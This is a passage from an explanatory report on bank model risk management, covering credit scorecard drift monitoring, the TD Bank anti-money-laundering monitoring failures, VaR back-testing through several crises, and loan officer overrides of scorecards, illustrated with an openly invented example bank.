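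Potgieter and colleagues propose that a bank first choose the largest acceptable change in any band's share, and then test whether the data show a larger one. They also show that if no band's share has changed by more than this tolerance, the overall default rate cannot have changed by more than the tolerance multiplied by the sum of the bands' default rates. At the invented bank, those rates add up to 23%, so a tolerance of one percentage point allows the overall rate to move by at most 0.23 percentage points, or 23 defaults among 10,000 borrowers. Managers can discuss whether the bank could absorb 23 extra defaults, which makes the tolerance more useful to them than a PSI of 0.1.

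### Early delinquency

All of these measures depend on the default rate in each band staying the same. Suppose a recession raises it by half in every band, while the shares stay at 16, 24, 36, 16 and 8%. Defaults reach 708, or about 7.1%. The PSI is still 0.053, because default rates do not appear in the formula. Du Pisanie and Visagie acknowledge this but do not cover the case, saying that lenders need other measures for it.

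Measures of how well a credit model predicts default have to come from repayments. The Federal Reserve and OCC asked for "early warning" metrics that start very shortly after a model's launch, as well as a full comparison of forecasts with defaults later. A lender might track the share of borrowers who are at least 30 days late three months after taking out a loan.

Say the developer found that this share was 4% in band 1. The bank makes 1,600 band 1 loans a year, or 400 a quarter, so it expects 16 late borrowers from each quarter's lending. If the rate has risen by half, it will see about 24. The standard deviation of the quarterly count is about 4, so 24 is two standard deviations above the expected number, which is worrying but could be bad luck. If the next quarter's loans are just as bad, the total is 48 against an expected 32, which is nearly three standard deviations too high.

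| Check on the first quarter's loans | Time from start of lending | Change it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and code | First day | Broken data feed or unapproved change |
| Shares in each band | Three months | New mix of borrowers |
| Share 30 days late after three months | Six months | More risk at the same score |
| Defaults within twelve months | Fifteen months | Size of the error in each band |

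Nine months' extra notice is valuable to a lender that makes new loans every day. But the measure works only if the relationship between early lateness and later default hasn't changed. For example, a bank that lets struggling customers skip payments will record fewer of them as late, regardless of how many eventually default.

### Thresholds and repairs

The agencies expected banks to set acceptable levels of error in their policies, along with procedures for reviewing and responding to anything worse. Setting these levels in advance helps because people can usually find a reason to accept a bad result once they have seen it. The invented bank might ask the model's owner to explain a PSI of 0.1 or an early-lateness count two standard deviations too high. It would refer a second bad quarter to the validators and to whoever can restrict the model's use.

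If only the mix of borrowers has changed, the scorecard needs no repair. If default rates have risen by half in every band, the developer can recalibrate the scorecard by keeping the points and changing only the constant in the regression, which doesn't change the ranking of borrowers. The scorecard predicts the log-odds of repaying, so lowering the constant raises the default forecasts. Subtracting 0.42 from every borrower's log-odds raises a default forecast of 3% (log-odds of 3.48) to about 4.5% (log-odds of 3.06), an increase of half. It raises a forecast of 12% to about 17%, slightly short of the 18% it should be. If defaults have doubled in only the two worst bands, changing the constant can't correct the forecasts, and the developer has to re-estimate the points.

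Under the 2011 guidance, an independent person should review the adjustment, and the bank should run the old and new versions in parallel and compare both with actual outcomes. If the adjusted model does no better than the original, it probably needs further changes before the bank adopts it. For a twelve-month default forecast, this comparison takes at least a year. In the meantime, the bank has to choose between a model it knows is wrong and one it has barely tested, and the agencies advised leaning towards conservatism.

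### How often to check

In 2011 the agencies let the frequency of monitoring vary with the type of model, the data available and the size of the risk, but they set a minimum of one review a year for every model. The review could simply confirm that the earlier validation was still good enough.

SR 26-2 sets no minimum for monitoring. The Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC say the frequency and scope of monitoring reports depend on the nature of the model, the availability of new data or methods, and the model's materiality, which means its purpose and how much of the bank's business depends on it. For an immaterial model, risk management may consist only of identifying it and watching its performance and any conditions that would make it material. The new text adds the relevance of data to the list of changes that monitoring should consider, but does not cover early-warning metrics or controls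 over code changes. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, a consultancy's summary, suggests that firms may keep annual reviews for their most material models.

A year was always an arbitrary interval between model reviews. A model that detects payment fraud can be out of date within weeks if criminals change their methods, while a scorecard whose defaults take twelve months to count may have only one new set of results at each yearly review. Still, a fixed date usefully makes staff review models that nobody is worried about. If the bank instead sets the interval by how risky it thinks a model is, wrongly judging a model safe will also delay the review that might correct the mistake.

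### Credit scores in the pandemic

The pandemic caused trouble for trading models and loan-loss reserves, but credit scores rose, even though American unemployment reached a record 14.8% in April 2020. According to the Philadelphia Fed's *Credit Dynamics Brief* (2024), the score at the 10th percentile rose from 535 in the first quarter of 2020 to 561 in the second quarter of 2021, while the score at the 90th percentile stayed at around 820.

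Part of the explanation is a change in what lenders reported. The CARES Act of March 2020 allowed homeowners with federally backed mortgages to suspend payments for up to a year, an arrangement known as forbearance. It also suspended payments on student loans held by the Department of Education. If a borrower was up to date when the suspension began, the lender had to keep reporting the loan as current, even though the borrower was paying nothing. Payment history is one of the main inputs to a credit score. *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020* (Goodman, Li and colleagues, 2021) concluded that these suspensions largely drove the rise in scores, and that recent payment history had probably become a less reliable sign of risk.

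Other researchers put more weight on credit cards. Kowalik, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak*, found that forbearance raised scores between March and September 2020, but that lower card utilisation contributed more. The Boston Fed's *Why did credit scores rise for households with low credit ratings* (2021) adds that relatively few households used the CARES Act forbearance programmes. Figures in Surane's *Fed: Almighty credit score isn't as reliable POST-COVID* fit a mixed explanation. Homeowners in forbearance gained an average of 14 points during the pandemic, while those who had not suspended payments gained 7, which mortgage forbearance can't explain.

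A suspended payment reported as current gives a lender a false signal. A lower card balance is a real reduction in debt, but it can also mislead a lender because it may not last if government money paid for it. A family of four earning under $150,000 received a one-time payment of $3,400 in April 2020, according to the Federal Reserve (2021). The St. Louis Fed's *The Role of Credit Scores in the Recent Rise in Credit Card* (2023) hypothesized that people with high scores after the pandemic were less financially stable than people with the same scores at other times.

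Inflated scores also make it harder to diagnose a change in the usual way, by looking at default rates within each band. Suppose 300 of the invented bank's original 1,000 band 1 borrowers have a default rate of 8%, better than the band's average of 12%. Relief payments lift their scores, and they move to band 2. The default rate among the remaining 700 is 13.7%, and the rate in band 2 rises from 6% to about 6.3%. Both bands look worse, although no borrower's risk has changed and the two bands together still produce 240 defaults. The scorecard forecasts 222 because it applies the old rates to the new shares, and the PSI is about 0.015.

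Something like this happened in the national figures. Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Credit Score Migration on Subprime Auto Loan*, found that movement between score categories played an important part in the delinquency rate of subprime borrowers, but did not claim that it accounted for everything. By the third quarter of 2023, overall delinquency rates on car loans and credit cards were also above their pre-pandemic levels, which moving borrowers between categories could not have caused.

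Lenders were sceptical of the scores at first. Goodman and colleagues found that the share of credit applicants in the lowest quarter of scores who succeeded in opening an account fell sharply early in the pandemic and stayed low, even as scores in that group rose. Banks also reported tighter lending standards. In May 2021 an analyst at the New York Fed warned that scores might be less informative, according to Insurance Journal's *Fed Warns Credit Scores ‘May Lose Some Power’ After Covid* (2021). Citizens Financial Group's head of consumer banking later called the scores "artificially inflated" and said that the bank had started relying on them less, according to Fox Business' *Loan delinquencies could be early sign of economic trouble*. Human judgment caught a distribution shift here, but Congress had announced the shift in a statute, and an executive speaking afterwards has good reason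 to say that the bank was prepared.

The scepticism may not have lasted. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, found that lenders loosened their standards in 2021, while credit scores were still high. Credit cards issued from 2021 to 2023 became delinquent much faster than those from other years. The bureau suggested that lenders had not realised they were taking on extra risk, according to Banking Exchange's *Increased Credit Card Delinquency Rates Caused by Lenders Taking More Risk*. The Boston Fed's *Are Recently Issued Credit Card Accounts More Risky?* (2025) revisited the finding. Prices and interest rates also rose sharply after 2021, so some of these borrowers might have fallen behind sooner even if lenders had judged their risk correctly.

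### TD Bank's transaction monitoring

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, kept its monitoring system much the same for about nine years while its products and risks changed, according to the Justice Department's charges in *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* (2024). Some employees saw the changes clearly and told their managers about them for years. In October 2024 the bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, and the bank and its US parent agreed to pay $1.8 billion in penalties.

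Banks have to report suspicious transactions to the Treasury. At a large bank, software checks transactions against rules called scenarios, such as one that flags cash deposits above a certain total within five days. Each match produces an alert, and an analyst decides whether to investigate or report it.

Between 2014 and late 2022, TD Bank added no scenarios to its transaction monitoring system and did not substantively change the limits in existing ones. It removed at least nine. It also excluded some categories of transaction from the system, including most cheques and all domestic payments through the automated clearing house, the network that handles direct debits and payroll. From January 2018 to April 2024, 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value went through without automated monitoring. These unmonitored transactions totalled $18.3 trillion and included many low-risk payments.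 The bank had made the first of these exclusions by 2008 and never systematically reviewed whether they still made sense.

TD Bank's handling of the payment app Zelle shows how monitoring can fail to keep up with a new product. The bank offered Zelle to customers from April 2017 but screened none of the payments until March 2020. In August 2020 it added Zelle to two scenarios designed for wire transfers, which flagged an account only if it received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. Suspicious Zelle activity typically consists of many small payments, and a personal account could send no more than $10,000 through Zelle in thirty days, so the scenarios covered activity that could hardly occur. In July 2021 the bank's executives told the OCC that they were monitoring Zelle with scenarios, which was literally true but did not mean that the monitoring was effective.

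A lender eventually learns which borrowers defaulted, but a bank may never learn which of the transactions its money-laundering system ignored were criminal. It can instead test a sample of transactions below the system's alert threshold. Suppose a scenario flags cash deposits above $10,000, and analysts examine 200 cases between $8,000 and $10,000. If they find 20 that they would have reported, the threshold is too high. From 2018 to 2022, TD Bank ran such tests on only one of its roughly 40 American scenarios. Early in 2018, a senior compliance executive had assured colleagues that the bank tested every scenario, unlike another bank that prosecutors had just penalised for stopping these tests.

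Staff proposed monitoring clearing-house payments after a risk assessment in 2012, and again in 2019 and 2020. Others asked for properly calibrated Zelle scenarios. In 2013 the OCC told the bank it needed procedures for developing new scenarios as risks changed. Internal auditors found the same gap in 2020, and it was still open a year later. The boards heard about the auditors' findings. Three sets of consultants also reported weaknesses between 2018 and 2021.

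Cost kept TD Bank from improving its monitoring system. Senior executives expected every department's budget to stay flat from year to year, which the bank called a "flat cost paradigm". It spent less on American anti-money-laundering work in 2021 than in 2018, while profits rose by about 26%. New scenarios would have raised costs immediately because they produce more alerts for analysts to review. Nearly all of the few changes the bank made reduced the number of alerts. Three criminal networks moved about $670 million through its accounts, and one of their leaders told investigators that TD Bank had by far the most permissive procedures of the many institutions he tried.

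A yearly review would not have fixed this, since the bank already had repeated warnings from its supervisor and auditors. The staff who gave the warnings could see the problem but had no influence over the budget. It is also unclear how far model risk guidance would now apply to such a system, because SR 26-2 excludes rule-based software, which could include a rule that flags deposits above a dollar limit. The agencies let each bank decide, through its own governance, what controls such tools need. Banks still have a legal duty to monitor for suspicious activity, which TD Bank failed to meet for years.

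## Back-testing: comparing forecasts with outcomes

Back-testing compares a model's forecasts with what later happened, on days not used to build the model. A trading desk can do this much sooner than a lender, because it can check a forecast of how much it could lose tomorrow by tomorrow evening. Supervisors have had a standard back-testing procedure for value-at-risk (VaR) since 1996, with a capital penalty for models that fail. The Russian default of 1998, the financial crisis and the crash of March 2020 have since tested that procedure.

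### From a daily forecast to a yearly count

The procedure comes from the *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) by the Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors. Each evening the bank calculates a one-day VaR at 99% for the positions it holds, meaning a loss it should exceed on only 1% of days. The next evening it compares that figure with the day's result.

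Suppose the VaR on Monday evening is $10 million. If the portfolio loses more than that on Tuesday, the bank records one exception, whether the loss is $12 million or $60 million. The bank adds up its exceptions over the latest 250 trading days, about a year, and repeats the formal count every quarter.

The bank also has to decide which profit or loss to use. VaR covers only the positions held on Monday evening, but Tuesday's reported result includes fees and gains or losses from that day's trading. If the old positions lose $12 million and the bank earns $3 million in fees, it reports a loss of $9 million and the exception disappears. The committee therefore urged banks to also test against a hypothetical result that assumes the positions did not change. Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2011), in *The pernicious effects of contaminated data in risk management*, found that many American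 and international banks were still including fees and intraday revenue, and that this could let a faulty model pass.

### What 250 days can prove

An accurate 99% VaR should produce 2.5 exceptions in 250 days, but the number will vary by chance. If each day is independent, the probability of exactly *k* exceptions is

P(*k*) = C(250, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(250 − *k*)

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. The chance of no exceptions at all is 0.99^250, or 8.1%. The chance of five or more is 10.8%, so about one accurate model in nine will look suspicious in any given year.

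If losses exceed a model's VaR on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, the model will average five exceptions a year. It still has a 43.9% chance of producing four or fewer, in which case a supervisor who investigated only at five or more would miss it. Lowering the threshold to three would catch about 88% of such models, but would also flag 46% of accurate ones.

More data would help. Over 1,000 trading days, a threshold of 15 exceptions would flag about 8% of accurate models and miss about 10% of those that produce exceptions twice as often as they should. But 1,000 trading days is about four years, so if a model stopped working last month, nearly all of its record would still come from the period when it worked.

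Because no single threshold works well, the Basel Committee divided the results into three zones. Green covers up to four exceptions, yellow five to nine, and red ten or more. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes the version for American banks, in which the main part of the capital requirement for trading is a multiplier times the sum of two ten-day figures. These are the current VaR and a "stressed" VaR calculated from a period of crisis. The table assumes that their sum is $100 million.

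| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Required capital | Chance if the model is accurate | Chance if exceptions are twice as frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 | $300 million | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | $340 million | 6.7% | 17.7% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | $350 million | 2.7% | 14.8% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | $365 million | 1.0% | 10.5% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | $375 million | 0.3% | 6.5% |
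| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | $385 million | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | $400 million | 0.03% | 3.0% |

The increases in the multiplier roughly correct the error that each count of exceptions implies. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that VaR covers 98% of days instead of 99%. If daily results follow a normal distribution, the 98% loss is 2.05 standard deviations and the 99% loss is 2.33, so VaR should be 1.14 times as large. Multiplying 3 by 1.14 gives about 3.4. Real trading losses have fatter tails than the normal distribution, so the committee made some allowance for that when it set the increases.

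By the same arithmetic, a VaR that is only 12% too low doubles the expected number of exceptions. Larger errors are much easier to catch. A 99% VaR at half its proper size, roughly the scale of JPMorgan's error in 2012, would produce about 30 exceptions a year under the normal distribution.

### Why the timing of exceptions matters

Suppose a bank has ten exceptions in 1,000 days, all of them in the last 50. Its overall rate is exactly 1%, but for the past ten weeks it has been losing more than its VaR one day in five. The VaR was too high for most of the period and far too low at the end, and the two errors cancel out in the total.

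If a model is accurate, an exception today should not make one tomorrow more likely, and the chance of three or more in a given ten-day period is about 1 in 9,000. A cluster therefore suggests that the model does not yet reflect a change in the market. Clustered losses are also more dangerous for the bank than the same losses spread over a year, because the bank has no time to earn back capital between them. Statisticians can test for clusters by checking whether exceptions follow one another too closely, but the Basel count is the same whether five exceptions occur in a week or over twelve months.

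Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, found this pattern in the first direct study of banks' own VaR figures. They used daily data from six large American banks, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. Accurate models should have produced around 36 exceptions over the roughly 3,640 bank-days, but the banks had 16. Fourteen of those came between August and October 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt, compared with about four expected for those months. The banks had only two exceptions in the rest of the sample, compared with more than 30 expected.

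Only one of the six banks had as many as five exceptions in those three months. The others had three or fewer in the whole sample, which would have left them in the green zone. One of these banks lost about 16 times that day's VaR in a single day, and the loss counted as one exception.

Berkowitz and O'Brien give several reasons why the VaRs were so high in normal times. Bank results included fees, which the VaRs left out, and some banks added up the VaRs of separate desks without allowing for gains on one to offset losses on another. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, suggested that supervisors' one-sided penalties were another reason. A bank whose VaR is too low risks a higher multiplier, while one whose VaR is too high only has to hold more capital than it needs.

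### How slowly VaR responds

Many banks calculate VaR by historical simulation. They apply the market movements of the past year or more to today's positions and find the loss exceeded on only 1% of days. With 250 days of data, that is roughly the third-worst loss. If the three worst losses are $12 million, $11 million and $10 million, the VaR is $10 million. After a new loss of $17 million, the third-worst is $11 million, so VaR rises by only 10%.

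A GARCH model responds much faster, because it forecasts tomorrow's variance from today's variance and the square of today's surprise. In the simplest version,

tomorrow's variance = ω + α × (today's surprise)² + β × today's variance

where ω, α and β are constants. Abboud and colleagues estimated α at about 0.29 and β at 0.59 for a simple mix of shares and bonds, using data up to early March 2020. With those values, and volatility starting at its long-run average, the same $17 million loss would raise a VaR of $10 million to about $23 million the next day.

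Berkowitz and O'Brien fitted a simple GARCH model to each bank's past trading results, without information about its current positions. In the three months after the Russian default, the GARCH VaRs rose by 80% to 250% at four of the five banks that had exceptions, while the banks' own VaRs changed by between −20% and +30%. Over the full sample, the GARCH model had exceptions on about 1% of days, though some still clustered.

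### The financial crisis

Large banks had almost nine years to learn from this between the Russian default and the next crisis. In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, O'Brien and Szerszeń (2014) followed five large American banks from the early 2000s through the crisis, which they date from June 2007. Before the crisis, the banks had almost no exceptions, and their average VaR was about twice the loss they actually exceeded on 1% of days. During the crisis, three of the banks exceeded VaR on 2.7% to 4% of days and the other two on 5% and 10%. Those rates would mean seven to 25 exceptions in a full year.

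Over the whole period, the exception rate at four of the five banks was statistically consistent with 1%, so those four would have passed a test of the long-run average alone. But the exceptions clustered at every bank, and almost all of them came during the crisis.

The banks' VaRs rose over months, while their results swung from day to day. On average, the banks used about three years of market history and updated it with a lag of about a month. The three better banks more than doubled their average VaR, but it was still only 40% to 70% of the loss they exceeded on 1% of days. At the other two, it was no more than 30%. GARCH models did better and their exceptions did not cluster, but they also had too many exceptions and tended to overreact after a very large loss. The banks' models had one advantage because they used current positions. At the three better banks, VaR predicted the size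 of the next day's gain or loss better than the GARCH models did.

A follow-up, *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017), found that VaRs were too high again after the crisis. *Value-at-Risk at Commercial Banks Before, During and After Financial Crisis* (Tran, Gilder and Joseph) also found that seven banks tended to overstate VaR between 2001 and 2014. Using a historical window would by itself produce much the same pattern, because the window still includes the earlier calm years when a crisis starts, and still includes the crisis days when the crisis ends.

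In the third quarter of 2007, some banks publicly reported far more exceptions than accurate models would produce. According to *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* (2007), a Risk.net news report, UBS had 16 exceptions at the 99% level, its first since 1998, and Credit Suisse had seven. An accurate 99% model would average about 0.6 in a quarter. Three other firms reported at the 95% level, where the expected number is about three. Bear Stearns had ten, Goldman Sachs had five and Lehman Brothers had three.

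Lehman's result was therefore almost exactly what an accurate model would produce, yet the firm collapsed a year later. Back-testing can only assess the risk that VaR is designed to measure, which is the loss on trading positions over a single day. It reveals little about whether a firm can still borrow, or about assets that hardly anyone is trading.

Back-testing can warn of later exceptions but not the first, because an exception is a loss that has already happened. UBS's 16 exceptions came about a year before the worst of the crisis, which was long enough to rebuild a model or sell positions. Merrill Lynch admitted that its VaR had "significantly underestimated actual losses", and Credit Suisse said it would revise its models to assume that different assets move together more closely.

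Even with the revision, Credit Suisse had enough exceptions to incur a penalty. Its *Form 6-K* (2009) shows that at the end of 2008 the bank was subject to an extra Swiss multiplier for banks with more than ten exceptions. The multiplier added 18 billion francs to its risk-weighted assets, the total on which supervisors base capital requirements. At the 8% that Switzerland then required, that came to about 1.4 billion francs of capital. Many better models would also have failed in the markets of late 2008, but the extra capital was required only after the losses it was supposed to help the bank absorb.

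### A bad model or an unusual market

When a bank's exceptions fall in the yellow zone, the Basel Committee's rules raise the multiplier unless the bank can show that its model is sound. To do that, the bank should document every exception and test individual trading units to find where the problem lies.

The committee grouped the possible explanations by how serious they are. The most serious is that the bank's systems miss some positions or miscalculate volatility, in which case the higher multiplier should apply. A model may also be too crude for some instruments, and the multiplier should be higher if this happens more often than at other banks. Chance and unusually volatile markets do not necessarily mean the model needs a redesign. VaR does not measure losses from trading during the day, though supervisors may still be concerned about them.

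Suppose a bank has six exceptions in a year. It traces one to a foreign office whose positions never reached the model, two to a missing risk factor for corporate bonds, and three to a single week in which markets fell sharply. If the supervisor disregards the three from that week, the remaining three would put the bank in the green zone. But the missing positions, which the count alone would not reveal, are the most serious finding and justify a higher multiplier even though they caused only one exception.

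"The market was unusual" is often a true explanation for forecast errors, but it is also a convenient way to excuse a flawed model. The market for mortgage securities was certainly unusual in 2007, but some firms had also based the risk of their super-senior tranches on the price history of safe corporate bonds. The turmoil exposed a bad assumption already in the model, which a supervisor would have excused by accepting the market as the explanation.

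The committee was stricter in the red zone, where it wanted the multiplier to rise to 4 automatically. It accepted that a major change in markets could cause many exceptions for the same reason, and that a supervisor might then tell the bank to update its model quickly instead of raising the multiplier. But it wanted supervisors to do this only in "the most extraordinary circumstances".

### March 2020

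Supervisors decided that the start of the pandemic qualified for relief. Nine of the most important banks in the United States had 57 exceptions in the first quarter of 2020, an average of 6.3 each, according to Abboud and colleagues at the Federal Reserve. Accurate models would have produced five or six exceptions across all nine banks. Without relief, the higher multipliers would have raised capital requirements by $3.3 billion across the industry.

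American regulators first let banks keep their end-2019 multipliers until September 2020 and asked them for data on what had caused each exception. The regulators later excluded every exception between 6 and 27 March 2020. They reviewed the others by hand, found that most came from month-end valuation adjustments or risks specific to one bank, and counted all of these remaining exceptions.

To see whether the banks' models were at fault, Abboud and colleagues ran standard models on a simple portfolio of shares, Treasury bonds and company bonds over the same quarter.

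| VaR model | Exceptions in the first quarter of 2020 |
|---|---|
| GARCH, updated daily | 6 |
| GARCH with parameters fixed in 2019 | 9 |
| Historical simulation | 9 |
| GARCH with parameters fixed in 2019 and data a week late | 11 |
| Average of the nine banks' own models | 6.3 |

The banks did about as well as the best of these, on much more complicated portfolios. Abboud and colleagues concluded that the market was mainly responsible. The relationship between past and future volatility had changed, with α rising from 0.29 to 0.39 in three weeks, so even a GARCH model fitted in early March would have underestimated the effect of each new shock.

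This is good evidence that the banks' models were no worse than the alternatives, but weaker evidence that the models were good. As Abboud and colleagues acknowledge, banks tend to set VaR too high in normal times, and that cushion probably prevented some exceptions. The table also shows that stale data and parameters caused up to five exceptions. Because regulators excluded every exception in the window, a bank that had been slow to update its model got the same relief as one that had not.

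The case for relief is that higher capital requirements could have made the crash worse. Banks were losing money on positions they already held, and regulators feared that they would respond to a higher requirement by trading and lending less. The largest banks also made more from new trades during those weeks than they lost on old positions, unlike in 2008, when there was little trading.

The argument against forgiving exceptions is that capital exists to absorb losses. If volatility has jumped and VaR has not caught up, the bank holds too little capital, whether or not a better model existed. Supervisors who forgive exceptions in every crisis also weaken the incentive to build models that respond quickly, because nearly all exceptions happen in crises. On balance, the relief of 2020 seems reasonable, because the turmoil was short and banks already had to hold capital for a crisis under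 the stressed VaR requirement. Such relief would be much harder to justify if the change in markets were lasting.

European supervisors reached similar conclusions. In March, the Bank of England's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020) let firms temporarily offset the effect of the new exceptions. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, attributed most exceptions to volatility and introduced its own exemption. In April, the European Central Bank cut a different part of the market-risk multiplier, the part that supervisors set, according to *ECB Banking Supervision provides temporary relief for capital requirements for market risk* (2020), a notice from Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA.

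Back-testing gave no useful advance warning in March 2020. The formal count of exceptions is quarterly, and the worst of the crash was over before the quarter ended. A bank's own risk managers could still tell from daily exceptions, within a week or so, that its VaR was too low, if someone was willing to act on two or three exceptions before the official count.

### The American and European rules

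As Abboud and colleagues described it in 2021, the US market risk rule sets the multiplier on the scale from 3 to 4 shown above and counts exceptions against hypothetical results. A bank's main federal regulator can order a different multiplier. The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation uses the same scale but counts exceptions against both actual and hypothetical results and takes the higher count.

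The Basel Committee has since replaced this approach in its standards, which bind banks only once a country adopts them. The back-testing chapter, *Internal models approach*, has an effective date of January 2023, but in 2025 the EU postponed its version of the new market-risk rules until January 2027. Under the new standards, capital depends on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, calculated for stressed conditions only, so requirements should jump less when markets become more volatile.

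Banks will still use VaR for the back-test, and exceptions can raise a new multiplier from 1.5 to 2. Each trading desk also has its own test, and a desk with too many exceptions can lose permission to use its model and have to apply a more conservative standard formula. The new standards let supervisors relax both penalties in a crisis, so they will again have to judge whether the model or the market caused the exceptions.

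## Overrides: when staff reverse a model in a single case

Finding fault with a model through back-testing takes hundreds of forecasts, but a loan officer may disagree with a scorecard over a single application. Most banks let officers act on that disagreement within limits. A low-side override approves an applicant whom the model would refuse for scoring below the cut-off, and a high-side override refuses an applicant whom the model would approve for scoring above it.

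A bank eventually learns how its low-side overrides turned out because it made those loans, but it can't learn the same about high-side overrides, where officers turned the applicant down. Most of the evidence about officers' judgment therefore comes from the loans they approved.

### Counting overrides

In its 1997 bulletin on scorecards, the OCC noted that vendors defined the two kinds of override the same way but calculated the rates differently. It recommended calculating the low-side rate as the share of applicants below the cut-off whom the bank approved, and the high-side rate as the share of applicants above it whom the bank refused.

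The invented bank has so far lent to applicants in all five score bands. Suppose it now refuses applicants in band 1 unless an officer makes an exception, and 10,000 people apply.

| Applicants | Number | Scorecard's decision | Reversed by officers | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band 1 | 1,000 | Refuse | 100 | 10% (low-side) |
| Bands 2 to 5 | 9,000 | Approve | 180 | 2% (high-side) |

If the bank divided all 280 overrides by all 10,000 applicants, it would report an override rate of 2.8%, which would not show that officers had reversed one in ten of the model's refusals.

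A bank can also lower its reported override rate by replacing the cut-off score with a band. Some banks sent everyone who scored between 190 and 210 to an analyst and left these applicants out of the override count. The OCC thought this inappropriate and wanted banks to count approvals below 210 as overrides. For example, if 1,000 people score below 190 and the bank approves 50 of them, it reports a low-side override rate of 5%. If another 400 score between 190 and 210 and the analyst approves 240, the OCC's method gives 290 approvals out of 1,400, or 21%. A bank also most needs to know whether the scorecard works for these marginal applicants.

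### Reasons and authority

According to the FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), banks decide where in the lending process to use scores, and they set cut-offs to suit their appetite for risk. The OCC sorted exceptions to the cut-off, or overrides, by reason. A policy override follows a special rule managers have set for certain applications. An informational override is based on facts the scorecard lacks, such as large deposits at the bank or good collateral. An intuitive override is based on the officer's gut feeling.

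Reason codes help a bank decide how to act on the results of overrides. If borrowers approved under a policy rule default too often, managers can change the rule. If informational overrides do well, the developer may be able to add the missing fact to the scorecard. Good intuition is harder to use because the developer can't add it to the scorecard, but the bank can at least find out which officers have it. The OCC wanted a report on all overrides by reason, showing their volume and later performance, and it wanted the bank's policy to set a maximum override rate. It accepted that overrides might rise for a while when a bank moved from human decisions to a scorecard. Banks were to phase out any overrides that did not prove effective.

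International rules also address overrides of internal ratings, the grades that some banks use to calculate their own capital requirements. SAMA's *Overrides* (2006), the Saudi central bank's now-lapsed version of the Basel II text, required banks to define when staff may override a rating, identify who approves overrides, and track their performance separately. These rules applied to changes in a model's inputs as well as its outputs, as do European guidelines, *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017). For example, if an officer raises an applicant's income to allow for an expected promotion, the applicant may get the loan because of that change, even though no one has reversed the scorecard's decision.

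Overrides also create a legal risk. A bank that lends on scores alone can treat two applicants differently because their scores differ. Once officers make exceptions, an examiner can compare a white applicant who got an exception with a black applicant who had a similar score and didn't get one. The OCC therefore wanted clear rules on who could override a score and when. BankersOnline, a trade site, reported hearing that OCC examiners looked for discrimination when overrides exceeded 10%, but warned that this threshold was not in any written procedure. The invented bank would be right at the threshold or far below it, depending on how it calculated its override rate.

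### What a high rate means

In their 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC accepted that experts will sometimes reverse the output of virtually any model. They took each override as an indication that the model has a limitation or is not performing as intended. They said banks should examine the reasons for overrides and track how the overrides perform. They described a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improve the results, as "often a sign" that the model needs revision or redevelopment.

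The argument from results is stronger than the argument from a high override rate. If officers regularly beat the scorecard, they know something it doesn't capture, and the bank should try to find out what. A high rate is more ambiguous, because officers may override a good scorecard when they don't understand it, don't trust it, or want to make more loans. In 1997 the OCC worried mainly about officers overriding good scorecards, and warned that excessive overrides would defeat the purpose of having one. FICO's *Model Management Best Practices* tells banks to ask both whether the officer understands scores and whether the model is deteriorating.

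The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) goes further in *Input and Output Overrides*, which requires a bank to recalibrate or replace any model that staff override frequently and materially. This prevents a bank from keeping a bad model for years and correcting it by hand. But it could force a bank to replace a sound model because its staff overrode it with poor judgment.

A low override rate is not always reassuring either. In the subprime case, officers who rejected bad risks that the credit score had missed were in effect making high-side overrides. When they stopped screening, a lender that recorded these refusals would have seen its override rate fall and might have concluded that the model was improving.

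### Six defaults instead of twelve

The officers at the invented bank approved 100 applicants from band 1, where the scorecard predicts a default rate of 12%. A year later, six of them have defaulted instead of the expected 12, so the officers seem to have chosen well.

If the scorecard is right about these borrowers and each defaults independently of the others, the probability of six or fewer defaults is

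P(6 or fewer) = Σ C(100, *k*) × 0.12^*k* × 0.88^(100 − *k*), for *k* from 0 to 6

This comes to 3.7%. The result is suggestive, but a bank with many branches is likely to see one like it by luck. If 20 branches each approve 100 such applicants and the scorecard is right about all of them, there is a 53% chance that at least one branch has six or fewer defaults. If head office picks out its best branch, that branch's result is therefore only weak evidence that its staff have good judgment.

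The 12% figure may also be too high a benchmark, because it is an average for the band and officers may have picked the applicants who scored just below the cut-off. If the scorecard's forecasts for these 100 people average 9%, the chance of six or fewer defaults is 19%, and there is hardly any evidence that the officers' judgement added anything. The bank should therefore compare the outcomes with the scorecard's forecast for each borrower.

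A larger sample would settle the matter. If 24 of 400 overridden loans defaulted, the default rate would still be 6%, but the scorecard would have predicted 48 defaults, with a standard deviation of about 6.5. A gap of more than three and a half standard deviations is very unlikely to be luck. At 100 overrides a year, though, the bank would need four years to collect that many, and its customers and officers might change in that time.

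Even then, the scorecard could be right about band 1 as a whole. If 100 of the 1,000 applicants have a true default rate of 6%, the average is still 12% if the other 900 have a rate of 12.7%. The officers would have found safer applicants within the band, which is the purpose of overrides. The bank should improve its forecasts by adding the information the officers used, if it can record it, but it has no reason to lower the forecast for everyone in band 1.

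### Applicants who leave no outcome

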